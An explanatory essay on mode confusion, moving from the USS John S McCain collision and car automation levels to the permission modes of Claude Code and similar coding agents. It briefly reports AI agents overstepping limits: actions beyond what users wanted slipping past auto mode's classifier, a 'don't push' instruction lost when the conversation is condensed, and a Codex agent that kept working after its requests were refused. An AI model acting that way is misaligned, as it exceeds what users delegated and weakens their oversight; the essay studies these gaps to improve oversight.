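| About 05:21 | Lee helm | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| About 05:23 | Aft steering | The emergency station has control |
| About 05:23:15 | Helm | The helmsman takes control back |
| Soon after 05:23:25 | Aft steering | The emergency station takes control again, and the rudder goes 33 degrees to the left |
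| About 05:23:58 | Aft steering | The ships collide |

The US Navy's investigation, *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, explains why the McCain turned. The helmsman had been holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to stay on course. When the steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to the center and the ship began to turn left, towards the tanker's path.

The captain ordered the ship to slow down, which made the turn worse. The throttles for the left and right propellers normally moved together, but the transfer had unlinked them. The lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the right one kept turning at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds, pushing the ship further to the left. The rate of turn roughly doubled, from 0.26 degrees per second at 05:21 to 0.5 at 05:23, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau.

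The lee helmsman therefore did not know that he could steer, or that his speed control moved only one engine.

### Why correct information did not help

The crew worked with touch screens. The lee helmsman could change the speed with an on-screen slider, which after the transfer moved one throttle instead of two. Any station could take the steering through a drop-down menu, according to a passage of the Navy's report quoted in a commentary on the collision (Paradies, 2017). According to the same passage, the console at aft steering correctly displayed the rudder's position, but the sailor there did not check it before taking control.

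The accounts differ on how the rudder then ended up 33 degrees to the left. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau describes a steering test, while the NTSB calls it an inadvertent input. Either way, the rudder turned the ship further towards the tanker when the crew needed to turn right.

The helmsman turned the wheel and the ship did not respond. He was right that his station was not steering the ship, but he wrongly concluded that the steering had broken down, since the wheel would have behaved the same way in that case. To tell the difference, he needed to know what the station next to him controlled. With a single set of controls, an indicator only needs to show the active mode. When several stations can take control from one another, each operator also needs to see which station has control. Otherwise, every display can be right about its own station while nobody knows how the whole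 ship is being controlled.

Believing that the steering had failed, the crew followed the emergency procedure and called on aft steering. This added to the confusion by bringing in a third station when they already couldn't keep track of two. Control then shifted between stations three times in about half a minute. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* later summed up the problem as confusion about "who had control of what".

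The bridge console had an emergency override button that the crew could have used without first working out where steering control had gone. In findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the NTSB concluded that pressing the button when the helmsman first reported the problem would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

Two people who supervise one AI agent from different windows could end up in a similar position. If one of them gives the agent more permissions for a task, the other's screen may still show the old settings. A stop command that works from either window, no matter who last changed the settings, would serve the same purpose as the override button.

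### Training, design and what changed

The Navy explained the collision mainly by the crew's mistakes and lack of knowledge, and there is good evidence for this. Several sailors who controlled the steering were on loan from a ship with a significantly different system, and even the senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer control. Training would probably have helped more here than it did in airliners, because this crew had trouble with a basic procedure and not just a rare situation.

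But according to the findings in PassageMaker, the touch-screen design made the errors more likely, and backup manual mode allowed crew at one station to take over the steering unintentionally. The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control, and the crew, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued. Even with good training, a design that relies on a tired sailor remembering unwritten steps needs changing.

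By March 2018, when Singapore published its report, the Navy had told its ships to broadcast their identity and position in busy waters. It was also planning larger crews, courses in bridge teamwork, closer tracking of nearby ships, and watch schedules that fit the body's sleep rhythm. These measures should make crews more alert and give other ships more warning, but they do not change how steering control moves between stations.

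The NTSB's later recommendations addressed this. WorkBoat's *NTSB releases report on Navy destroyer John S McCain* reports that the agency wanted the Navy to use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. This would reserve the mode that allows one-sided takeovers for situations that justify it, such as when a station has stopped working and the crew cannot release control from it.

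## Cars that do part of the driving

A growing number of cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves, and the mode determines whether the driver may look away from the road. Ships and airliners have trained crews who can check one another, but most car drivers learn their car's modes from a manual, a salesperson or trial and error, and usually nobody beside them is watching the display.

### Who has to watch the road

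SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself on any road. The most important boundary for oversight is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in whenever the car makes a mistake, with or without a warning. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may do something else, but must take over when the car requests it.

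International rules make the same distinction. UNECE (2024), the United Nations commission that publishes the rules, says drivers using the assistance systems covered by Regulation 171 "always remain responsible for vehicle control". Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and UNECE describes the active system as "in primary control of the vehicle".

The two levels can look the same from the driver's seat. In both, the car steers itself and keeps its distance from the one ahead. They differ in whether the driver or the car must notice a stopped truck, and the car's movements don't show which until a truck appears. Whether the driver's hands are on the wheel is no longer a reliable clue either, because some Level 2 systems now let drivers take them off.

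One car can have all these arrangements. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Dutch research organization TNO, tested a BMW 740d. In its Assisted Driving Mode, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Assisted Driving Mode Plus lets them take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road, though the word "Plus" doesn't indicate which of the two duties has been removed. Personal Pilot, the Level 3 mode, removes both duties until the car signals the driver to take over.

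Personal Pilot also depends on 34 conditions listed in the owner's manual. For example, the car must be in a traffic queue and moving at less than 60 km/h, the road must be dry, and the driver must not be wearing gloves. A driver reading a newspaper cannot keep track of all these conditions and has to rely on the car to signal that the mode is ending.

Even the researchers could not work out all the modes from the manual. It did not make clear which mode followed Personal Pilot, and they had to drive the car to learn that it was fully manual. According to the manual, lights in the steering wheel rim would also glow green in the assisted modes. In the tests, the rim lit up only for take-over requests, although the researchers had switched the option on. A driver who had studied the manual might have thought the unlit rim meant that the assistance was off.

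### An ordinary cruise control, state by state

Much simpler technology can surprise a driver in the same way. The cruise control that surprised Degani on the exit ramp had a switch, two buttons and no automatic steering. Andre and Degani worked through its five states, using the 40 mph speed Degani had stored. The effect of lifting a foot from the accelerator depends on the state.

| State of the cruise control | How the car gets there | What happens when the driver, at 60 mph, lifts their foot |
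|---|---|---|
| Off | The driver switches it off | The car slows and keeps slowing |
| On, no speed stored | The driver switches it on | The car slows and keeps slowing |
| On, speed stored | The driver brakes while the cruise control is engaged | The car slows and keeps slowing, unless the driver presses "resume" |
| Engaged but overridden | The driver presses the accelerator to go faster than 40 | The car slows to 40, then the cruise control holds it there |
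| Active | The driver presses "set speed" or "resume", or an overridden car slows to 40 | Does not arise: the driver's foot is already off and the car is holding 40 |

Degani's cruise control was in the fourth state, but he expected the car to behave as it would in the first. The driver presses or slides something to cause every change of state except the one from "overridden" to "active", which the car's falling speed triggers without any action by the driver at that moment. A tap on the brake at the top of the ramp would have put the cruise control into the third state, and the car would have gone on slowing as planned.

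The controls looked the same in the second and fourth states, and the car behaved the same way for most of the ramp. From 60 down to 40, it slowed as a car without cruise control would. Degani could have watched the speedometer closely and still seen nothing wrong until the engine took over. With a light that stayed on while the cruise control was engaged, he would have had the whole ramp to notice the problem.

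Pressing a pedal can still change the mode in newer cars. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, has a hands-free mode and a mode that requires hands on the wheel. If a driver in the hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to the hands-on mode, so a driver who only wanted to go faster must now also hold the wheel.

### Drivers who misjudged the mode

Van der Ploeg and colleagues summarize three earlier studies on real roads. In the first, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley (2017) drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded mode confusion as the most frequent problem. Endsley blamed the position of the automation lever, just below the turn signal. Several times the car sped up when Endsley had meant to change lanes. Moving the wrong lever is an ordinary slip, and it leads to a mode error only if the driver doesn't realize what the lever has switched on.

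The problem was clearer in Banks and colleagues (2018), where drivers often assumed that the car was in one mode when it was in another, although they were alert and wanted to stay in control. Wilson and colleagues (2020) described people who thought that a Tesla was steering when it was only controlling its speed, or when they were driving manually. Many discovered the mistake from the car's behavior or from the researchers rather than the display. One man noticed that he was having to steer, and only then saw that the large blue automation symbol was missing. None of the errors in the three studies led to a dangerous situation, perhaps partly because these drivers were still paying attention.

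The most useful recent experiment put Levels 2 and 3 in the same car. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. All commuted by car and already used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Before the drive, they heard the kind of explanation of both levels that a dealer might give with a new car. A researcher hidden in the back seat drove during the Level 3 stretches, which lasted about eight minutes in each direction.

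| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2, where they had to stay on | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3, where they could come off | 12 | 3 |
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Did not know which mode they were in after a take-over request | 3 | 3 |

The drivers also tried 19 times to start Level 3 when it was unavailable. The number of drivers who did so is four in the paper's text but 15 in its table, so only the count of attempts is usable.

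The last row of the table is the best evidence of mode error, because these drivers said they were unsure. All three cases came at a driver's first take-over request. Two of the three drivers had been using Level 2 before Level 3 began and expected the car to return to it, but it went to manual. If a driver assumes this and doesn't check, nobody is steering. The accidental switch-offs resemble Degani's problem, since the drivers pressed a pedal without knowing it would change the mode. They noticed the change after a while but didn't understand why it had happened, and some did it again.

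The first two rows show opposite errors with very different consequences. Someone who treats Level 3 as Level 2 wastes some effort, while someone who treats Level 2 as Level 3 may leave the car unsupervised. The earlier AI agent example had the same imbalance, between an unexpected edit and a stalled download.

Sixteen drivers are too few for a reliable error rate. If five of 16 take their hands off, the true share among similar drivers could be from about one in ten to almost six in ten. Researchers also sat in the car throughout, which may have made drivers more careful or more willing to experiment. *Mind over Matter*, a paper by the same three researchers, also describes 16 drivers, two levels and two displays. It seems to draw on the same drives, so it should not count as a second confirmation. It also reports, from the interviews, that drivers' preconceptions were a major source of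 the errors, whichever display they saw.

### What the car has to show

Regulation 157 specifies how a Level 3 car must show that its automated driving system is active. For as long as the system is active, the car must display a dedicated symbol, such as a steering wheel or a vehicle with the letter "A" or the word "AUTO", and a second indication that the driver can notice from the corner of the eye, for example on the rim of the steering wheel. The second indication must flash or change color when the system requests that the driver take over. The request itself must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and must escalate within four seconds.

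The regulation treats the end of the mode differently. The active symbol may disappear, a kind of change that pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator were slow to notice. The car must therefore also sound a warning, unless the driver has just heard one with the take-over request. This is a sensible precaution, although Kim and colleagues report that drivers in Wilson's study failed to notice that they had switched off the automation even when a sound accompanied the change on the display.

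Mercedes-Benz has fitted a few cars with turquoise exterior lights that come on while the Level 3 system is driving. California and Nevada approved them in 2023. Police officers and other drivers can see from the lights why the person behind the wheel may be looking at a screen, but the lights are not meant for that person, who most needs to know the mode. Only two brands sold Level 3 cars when van der Ploeg and colleagues wrote, so crash figures cannot yet show whether the lights make anyone safer.

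The evidence about the wording of displays inside the car is better. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) surveyed online 1,080 people who had used Level 2 systems. Each person saw one of 45 dashboard images and answered questions about who was controlling the car and whether the driver's hands had to be on the wheel.

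With no sign about hands, 82.5% correctly answered that their hands had to be on the wheel. An icon of hands on a wheel raised this to 87.8%, and the icon with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" raised it to about 94%. The icon and words together removed about two thirds of the wrong or unsure answers. But the test was easy, because the introduction to the questionnaire had already told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel, and the best display repeated the answer. It is more worrying that, without a sign, more than one in six people still answered wrongly or were unsure, even though none of them was driving at the time.

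The researchers also varied how the images showed the lanes, the car ahead and the gap to it, which is how manufacturers usually indicate that the assistance is on, but these changes made no measurable difference. People disagreed about who was in control whichever version they saw. More than 30% thought the car was fully responsible for speed and distance, and more than 8% thought the driver was. People learned more from a sentence about their own duty than from a picture of what the car was doing. This supports the earlier suggestion, drawn from Boeing's proposed cockpit, that an agent's display should state what the agent can do without asking.

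Regulators do not yet test whether drivers understand a car's displays. Type approval, the official check that a new model must pass before sale, does not seriously take into account how well driver and system work together, according to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. One reason is that understanding is hard to measure. In TNO (2023), 23 people watched clips of cars switching to or from automated driving, then filled in a nine-item questionnaire about mode confusion. Their answers reliably separated clear displays from deliberately ambiguous ones, but questions meant to test comprehension more objectively were less useful. The questionnaire could help an inspector reject a bad display, but it is less likely to detect a driver who is wrong about the mode and does not feel confused.

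### Mode error or overtrust

A skeptic can reply that drivers crash because they stop watching, and that most of them know which mode they are in. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its abilities justify, and a driver can do that even when they can see the mode indicator clearly. Two fatal crashes in 2024 give this reply some support. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on a highway at over 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The crashes killed three people, according to the NTSB's investigation, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

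The driver in the San Antonio crash told police that BlueCruise had been on. The car's records suggest that he was keeping track of its mode changes, at least earlier in the trip. The car switched twice from hands-free to hands-required and displayed a reminder, and each time he put his hands on the wheel within two seconds. But he was also looking at the navigation screen. The car warned him to watch the road 29 seconds before impact and again at 8 seconds. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. A glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the timer for the next warning, and the monitoring system classified him as attentive.

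The NTSB blamed distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and that explanation is convincing. A simple mode error is unlikely to explain the crash because, even if the driver had confused the hands-free and hands-required modes, every mode of this car required him to watch the road.

He may still have misunderstood what the mode did. Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. This was meant to avoid sudden braking for bridges and road signs. The owner's manual did not mention it. A driver could have known which mode the car was in, read the manual, and still expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle. Investigators could not ask the driver about this because he declined an interview through his attorney.

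The Philadelphia crash has even less to do with modes. The driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was going 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. A better mode indicator would hardly have helped. In a CNN report carried by KVIA, Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This doesn't contradict the NTSB's criticism, which was about what the system let drivers do when it was working as designed.

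Two crashes can't show how common each cause is, and studies often can't either. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025) criticizes researchers for inferring what drivers know from what they do. They credit drivers with mode awareness when their behavior suits the mode, and call it mode confusion when it doesn't. Some researchers also use "mode confusion" for any false belief about a car's abilities, as *Do I have it?* (2026) does, so rates from different studies may not measure the same thing.

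Kim and colleagues offer several explanations for why the five Gothenburg drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2. The drivers may not have understood the instructions, may have thought they were in Level 3, or may have known the mode but come to trust the car more after it drove well in Level 3. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, which looks like a deliberate test of the car. In the other nine, video of the driver's hands isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

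To separate the causes, a study has to record the car's actual mode and ask the driver which mode the car is in and what the driver has to do in that mode.

| Cause | Which mode does the driver name? | What does the driver say about their duty? | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode error | The wrong one | Correct for the mode they named | A clearer mode indicator |
| Misunderstood mode | The right one | Wrong | A display that states the duty, or training |
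| Overtrust | The right one | Correct, but they expect the car to cope without them | Experience of what the car can't handle |
| Inattention | The right one | Correct, and they meant to do it | Better monitoring of attention |

The last two rows need a further question, such as whether the car would brake for a stopped vehicle. Timing also matters, because drivers questioned while driving may check a display they would otherwise have ignored, and those interviewed afterwards may have worked out the answer since. A researcher could reduce both problems by asking each driver only once, at an unexpected moment, with the display briefly blank. Van der Ploeg and colleagues recommend combining methods, and describe one that uses both tests of a driver's knowledge and records of their gaze and driving.

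An experiment can also vary one possible cause at a time. If drivers in a car with only Level 2 let go of the wheel as often as drivers who alternate between Levels 2 and 3, confusion between the two levels can't be the main reason. According to Kim and colleagues, Feldhütter and colleagues (2018) made this kind of comparison and found more mode errors when drivers alternated. Having several levels in one car therefore seems to cause errors in addition to any overtrust that a single level produces.

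After a crash, investigators depend on what the car recorded. One of Ford's data programs captured mode changes on the San Antonio trip but not whether the driver or the car had made them. The NTSB wants regulators to require records of when these systems are available and engaged and what alerts they give. Those records should also show who or what changed the mode, because otherwise investigators can't use them to distinguish a driver who chose a mode from one who never noticed the car choosing it. An AI agent's log has the same gap if it lists the agent's actions without the permission mode in force and who or what last changed it.

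## Claude Code: six permission modes and one line of status text

Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have six permission modes to tell apart. When they run it in a terminal, a window for typed commands, the status bar shows the active mode in a few words. This display is better than the one the Royal Majesty's officers had because it is on the screen the developer is already using. But knowing the mode's name is only part of mode awareness, and in Claude Code the same name can stand for different sets of allowed actions.

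### What each mode allows

The labels below come from Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026. The sets of allowed actions also draw on the September version of the same page, *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | Text in the status bar | What runs without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | ⏸ manual mode on | Reading files |
| Accept edits | ⏵⏵ accept edits on | Reading and editing files, and some commands that create, move, copy or delete them |
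| Plan | ⏸ plan mode on | Reading files and, in many sessions, commands that a second AI model approves |
| Auto | ⏵⏵ auto mode on | Nearly everything that the second model does not block |
| Don't ask | ⏵⏵ don't ask on | Reading files, and actions the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | ⏵⏵ bypass permissions on | Nearly everything |

Anthropic recommends bypass permissions only in isolated environments, where the agent cannot damage the user's own computer.

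"Don't ask" is the easiest label to misread. In this mode Claude Code refuses every action that would otherwise need a prompt, but the label sounds like permission to go ahead without asking. The mode allows almost the same actions as Manual does without a prompt. This strict mode also has the same double arrow as bypass permissions, which makes it easier to misread. Few people will meet it by accident, because it is meant for automated runs and users can't reach it with the keys that switch between the other modes.

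In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written about particular actions. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder. Most other actions go to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The classifier considers the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions and decides whether to block the new one. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task.

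Even a user who knows the documentation by heart can say only what auto mode will probably allow, because part of that depends on how a model classifies each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written before auto mode became the default, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true rate for actions wrongly let through could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

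The modes also can't be ordered so that each one allows everything the previous one did. The next table shows how four of them treat ordinary actions in the project folder when the user has written no rules.

| Action | Manual | Accept edits | Auto | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a file | Prompts | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| Delete a file with a shell command | Prompts | Runs | Classifier decides | Refused |
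| Run the project's tests | Prompts | Prompts | Classifier decides | Refused |
| Send code to the shared repository | Prompts | Prompts | Classifier decides | Refused |

A developer who switches from auto mode to accept edits mode to be more careful will see more prompts about tests but lose the check on deletions. By default, auto mode's classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, while accept edits mode has no such rule.

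User-written rules can upset the order further. Many developers approve types of shell command in advance, so Manual no longer prompts for them. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules until the user leaves it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have practically equivalent rules, but it doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Even if they are shares of those with rules, they amount to nearly a quarter of active users. For these users, "manual mode on" can mean that almost any command runs without review, and switching to auto mode adds a check.

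### One label, several allowed sets

The status text is "accept edits on", but the mode also approves seven common file commands, including two that delete. Even someone who reads the documentation could miss this, because the September page's summary table lists four harmless-looking commands followed by "etc.", and the two that delete appear only in a later paragraph. The approval covers only folders the user has opened to the agent, and the agent must still ask before deleting the whole project folder. But a deleted file may be impossible to recover if the developer never saved it in version control. In the notation used earlier, deletion belongs to *A*, the set of actions actually allowed, but probably not to *B*, the set the operator believes is allowed.

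Plan mode has a bigger gap between label and behavior. The agent should read the code and write a plan, but edit nothing until the user approves. In most sessions Claude Code blocks edits during planning, so plan mode is an enforced mode, one whose limits are imposed by software whatever the model tries to do. In interactive terminal sessions where bypass permissions is available, Claude Code doesn't block edits. The model is still instructed not to edit, but if it tries to, the edit runs without a permission prompt. In those sessions plan mode is an instructed mode, one whose limits exist only as instructions to the model.

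Sessions also differ in how they handle shell commands during planning, which may go to the classifier, prompt the user, or run without either check. The status bar reads "plan mode on" in all three cases. A user who learned the mode in a session that blocks edits has no reason to suspect that another session doesn't. Anthropic could correct the display without changing any permissions by using a label such as "plan mode on, edits not blocked".

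An update can change an allowed set too. When Anthropic first described auto mode, the classifier blocked Claude from sending code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that everyone builds on. After two changes, the September documentation listed this among the actions allowed by default. Claude Code's changelog for 9 November (Anthropic, 2026) records that add-ons Claude writes now turn on without asking in both auto mode and bypass permissions mode. These may be reasonable decisions, but a developer who last learned about auto mode in the spring now has *B* wrong, and the label hasn't changed.

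The set of actions the agent may take without approval can grow during a session. If a user in auto mode types "don't push", meaning that the agent should not send code to the repository, the classifier will block attempts to push. But the classifier doesn't store the instruction as a rule. It rereads the conversation at every check, and Claude Code condenses the conversation when it gets too long. If the condensed version omits the instruction, the classifier may allow the push. The user's belief that pushes are blocked would then be wrong, with no change in the status bar. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

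Other screens use different names for the modes. The extension for the VS Code editor calls accept edits "Edit automatically". In sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, the menu shows "Accept edits" for the mode called Manual elsewhere, because those sessions automatically approve file edits in every mode. "Accept edits" is the more accurate label there, but developers can't assume that a name means the same thing on every screen.

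A second screen can also show the wrong mode. Users can follow a session on their own computer from a phone or a website, but according to the September documentation, the remote menu does not change if someone at the computer switches to bypass permissions. In some sessions, earlier versions of Claude Code didn't report the mode to the remote screen at all. Anthropic noted that this affected only the label, since the prompts followed the actual mode. An unexpected prompt reveals the mistake when the actual mode is stricter than the label, but there may be no prompt to reveal it when the actual mode is looser. The John S. McCain's helmsman, by contrast, felt that his wheel had stopped working.

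The problem also occurs outside Claude Code. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer sometimes approved an action, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user. Drafting an email is a minor action, but a user who chose that setting would expect to approve it personally.

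### How the mode changes

In the terminal, pressing Shift+Tab repeatedly takes the user from auto to Manual, then to accept edits, plan and back to auto. Entering auto mode requires no confirmation. If bypass permissions is available in the session, it comes between plan and auto, so a user cycling to auto passes through it.

When the agent has finished a plan and is waiting for a decision, Shift+Tab approves the plan and the agent starts editing. As in the text editor, one input does two things depending on a state the user may have overlooked. Someone who presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode just as the approval prompt appears can approve a plan they haven't read. The September documentation said that Shift+Tab would leave plan mode without approving a plan. The November version warns users to press Esc first if the prompt is open. The warning helps those who read it, but a separate key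 for approval would remove this source of error.

Approving a plan in the ordinary way also changes the mode. The prompt offers two ways to approve. With the first, the user then approves each edit. The second usually reads "Yes, and use auto mode", but it switches to automatic acceptance of edits if auto mode is unavailable, or to bypass permissions if the user started the session with that mode enabled. The wording changes to match the mode, and the bypass version is partly in capitals, but a user who picks the same line out of habit can still end up in any of three modes.

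A prompt about a single command may also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who picks it decides about both this command and all the commands that follow. Designers have a good reason to combine the two decisions, because people want to change the mode when prompts become annoying. The option names both effects, unlike the accelerator pedal in a car.

Auto mode can also pause without a command from the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total count continues through the session until it reaches 20. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

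The pause is an indirect mode change in the safer direction. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty switched to a weaker method with a brief chirp, whereas Claude Code falls back to human review and puts a prompt on the screen. The return to auto mode is more likely to cause an error. Suppose the classifier blocks three attempts to change a test server, and the user then approves a fourth. The user has just considered one action carefully and may expect to be asked about the next. Instead, the next action goes to the classifier, or runs without any review if it is a file edit in the project folder. None of the six documented labels is for a paused auto mode, so the status bar has no distinct word for the state that has just ended.

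Claude Code handles some other transitions well. When a user changes modes while the classifier is still checking an action, Claude Code discards the verdict if the new mode would not have required the check, then prompts the user or refuses the action. It also refuses an action when server-side review produces no verdict. Until Anthropic added a notice in November, the main view showed nothing when this happened to a subagent (a helper agent that the main one starts for part of a task). Such a refusal is safe, but without a notice the user can't tell why the work has stopped.

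### When the default stopped being Manual

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial for some customers on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At first, sessions started in the mode then called "default", which prompts before most actions, unless the user chose auto mode.

In early July, Anthropic renamed that mode "Manual" in the terminal, the help text and the code-editor extensions. According to Anthropic's release notes, the old name, "default," still works in settings, and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), a summary on a Japanese technology company's blog, reports that existing configurations will keep working. "Manual" is a better name because it describes how the mode behaves, and because the mode would soon stop being the default.

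On 14 August, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Anthropic also announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team. In settings files, however, the value "default" still means Manual. A developer who doesn't know this history may see "default" in a colleague's file and wrongly conclude that new sessions start in auto mode.

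Anthropic notified users of the change. The first time a session starts in auto mode because of the new default, the terminal shows a notice at the top of the session. In VS Code, a card stays on the new-conversation screen until the user dismisses it. People who had chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time question about switching. The VS Code card is the better design because it stays until the user acts, like the alarms the NTSB wanted, which sound until someone silences them. A single line at the top of a terminal is easy to miss if the user is already typing, and after that only the ordinary status text distinguishes the new default from the old.

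According to the September page, the first session after an upgrade to a version with the new default usually still started in Manual, so a user who upgraded, checked the mode and saw no change could find the next session in auto. VS Code saves the last mode the user picked if it was Manual, Edit automatically or Auto, while the desktop app saves a choice for each folder. To predict the starting mode, a user needs to know which program they are in, what they last chose there and what their employer has set, so it is easier to read the status bar if they remember to.

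Auto mode may still have been the right default. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass permissions, which has no classifier, and in Anthropic's own test with 1,053 people, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the people did. But developers can misunderstand even a safer default. A developer who thinks Claude Code will ask before sending code to the shared repository may leave it running unattended.

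### What practitioners think they understand

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, provide the closest look at how well people who use such agents at work feel they understand them. They interviewed 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used Claude Code, between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared in a larger group.

In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood the agent's behavior, 24.3% partially, and 0.9% not at all. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described partial or no understanding. The groups and questions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. One possible reason for the gap is that people find it easier to tick "fully" than to explain in an interview how an agent decides when to ask for permission. Several interviewees felt confident about the output they could see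 but much less confident about what the agent did to produce it. Sarter and Woods found similar hidden gaps in pilots' understanding.

Asked about the limits to anticipating what agents do, 62.6% of survey respondents also said they sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, which seems inconsistent with full understanding. Most relied on checks during or after the work. 73.9% reviewed the changes by hand, and 67.0% looked at logs or the agent's displayed reasoning. People can use these checks to see what an agent has done, but not to learn what it may do next without asking.

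One screening question came close to measuring mode awareness. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed agents requesting permission before taking actions, and eight of the 115 said no. Those eight may have used modes that never prompt, or they may have approved prompts without thinking of them as permission requests. The survey did not record which mode each person used, so there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

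Two interview participants could not tell where the boundary was. One was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask first. After the participant refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. It may have found a permitted way to continue, but the participant couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The other participant found individual permission messages easy to understand, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing once permissions were bypassed. Both had lost an informal mode indicator when the permission prompts stopped.

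Some participants asked for better displays, including one who wanted a persistent place to see which permissions were active. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 57.9% wanted lasting information or audit logs, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions. A log helps reconstruct an error afterwards, but a view of active permissions would be more useful for preventing one, because it would show what the agent is allowed to do and not just the mode's name.

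Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overestimate how well they understand something. But in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understood code they had written with AI help, and found that those who thought they understood it better generally did. That supports using self-ratings to compare people, but it doesn't show that the 73.0% are right about themselves, and understanding one's code is different from knowing an agent's permissions.

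### The experiment nobody has published

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked users of an AI agent to name the active mode or predict which actions will run without a prompt. Sarter and Woods asked pilots such questions more than 30 years ago. Research on agents has mostly measured other things, such as what people would allow. For example, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied users' preferences about data access to predict their decisions.

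The gap matters because some harms depend on what the user believed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, defines a boundary violation as an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. An investigator can't identify such a violation from the agent's log alone. The agent may have broken a limit or stayed within one that the user misunderstood.

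The closest experiment is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action, and another answered only the prompts that an AI reviewer forwarded. The third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

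The people who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than those who decided on every action. Yet their ratings of their control, their understanding and the system's predictability did not reliably differ from the other groups' ratings. If ratings barely change when protection changes this much, they are a poor substitute for testing what people know. In the third group, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically, whatever the participant had chosen. Yan did not ask participants whether they had expected that. Yan had fixed in advance how each design would treat every action, so it would have been easy to have participants write their rules and then mark whether each action would run, trigger a prompt or be blocked.

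A fuller test would recruit regular users of a coding agent and give them a simulated project in which no command can do real damage. Each person would work on a task for about an hour, long enough to stop thinking about the mode. For half of them, the mode would change during the task, for example when they approved a plan or when auto mode resumed after a pause. The rest would stay in one mode throughout.

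As in the test suggested earlier for drivers, the screen would go blank once, at an unexpected moment, and the participant would answer three questions:

1. Which mode is active?
2. For each of ten actions, would it run, prompt you or be refused?
3. What could change the mode from here?
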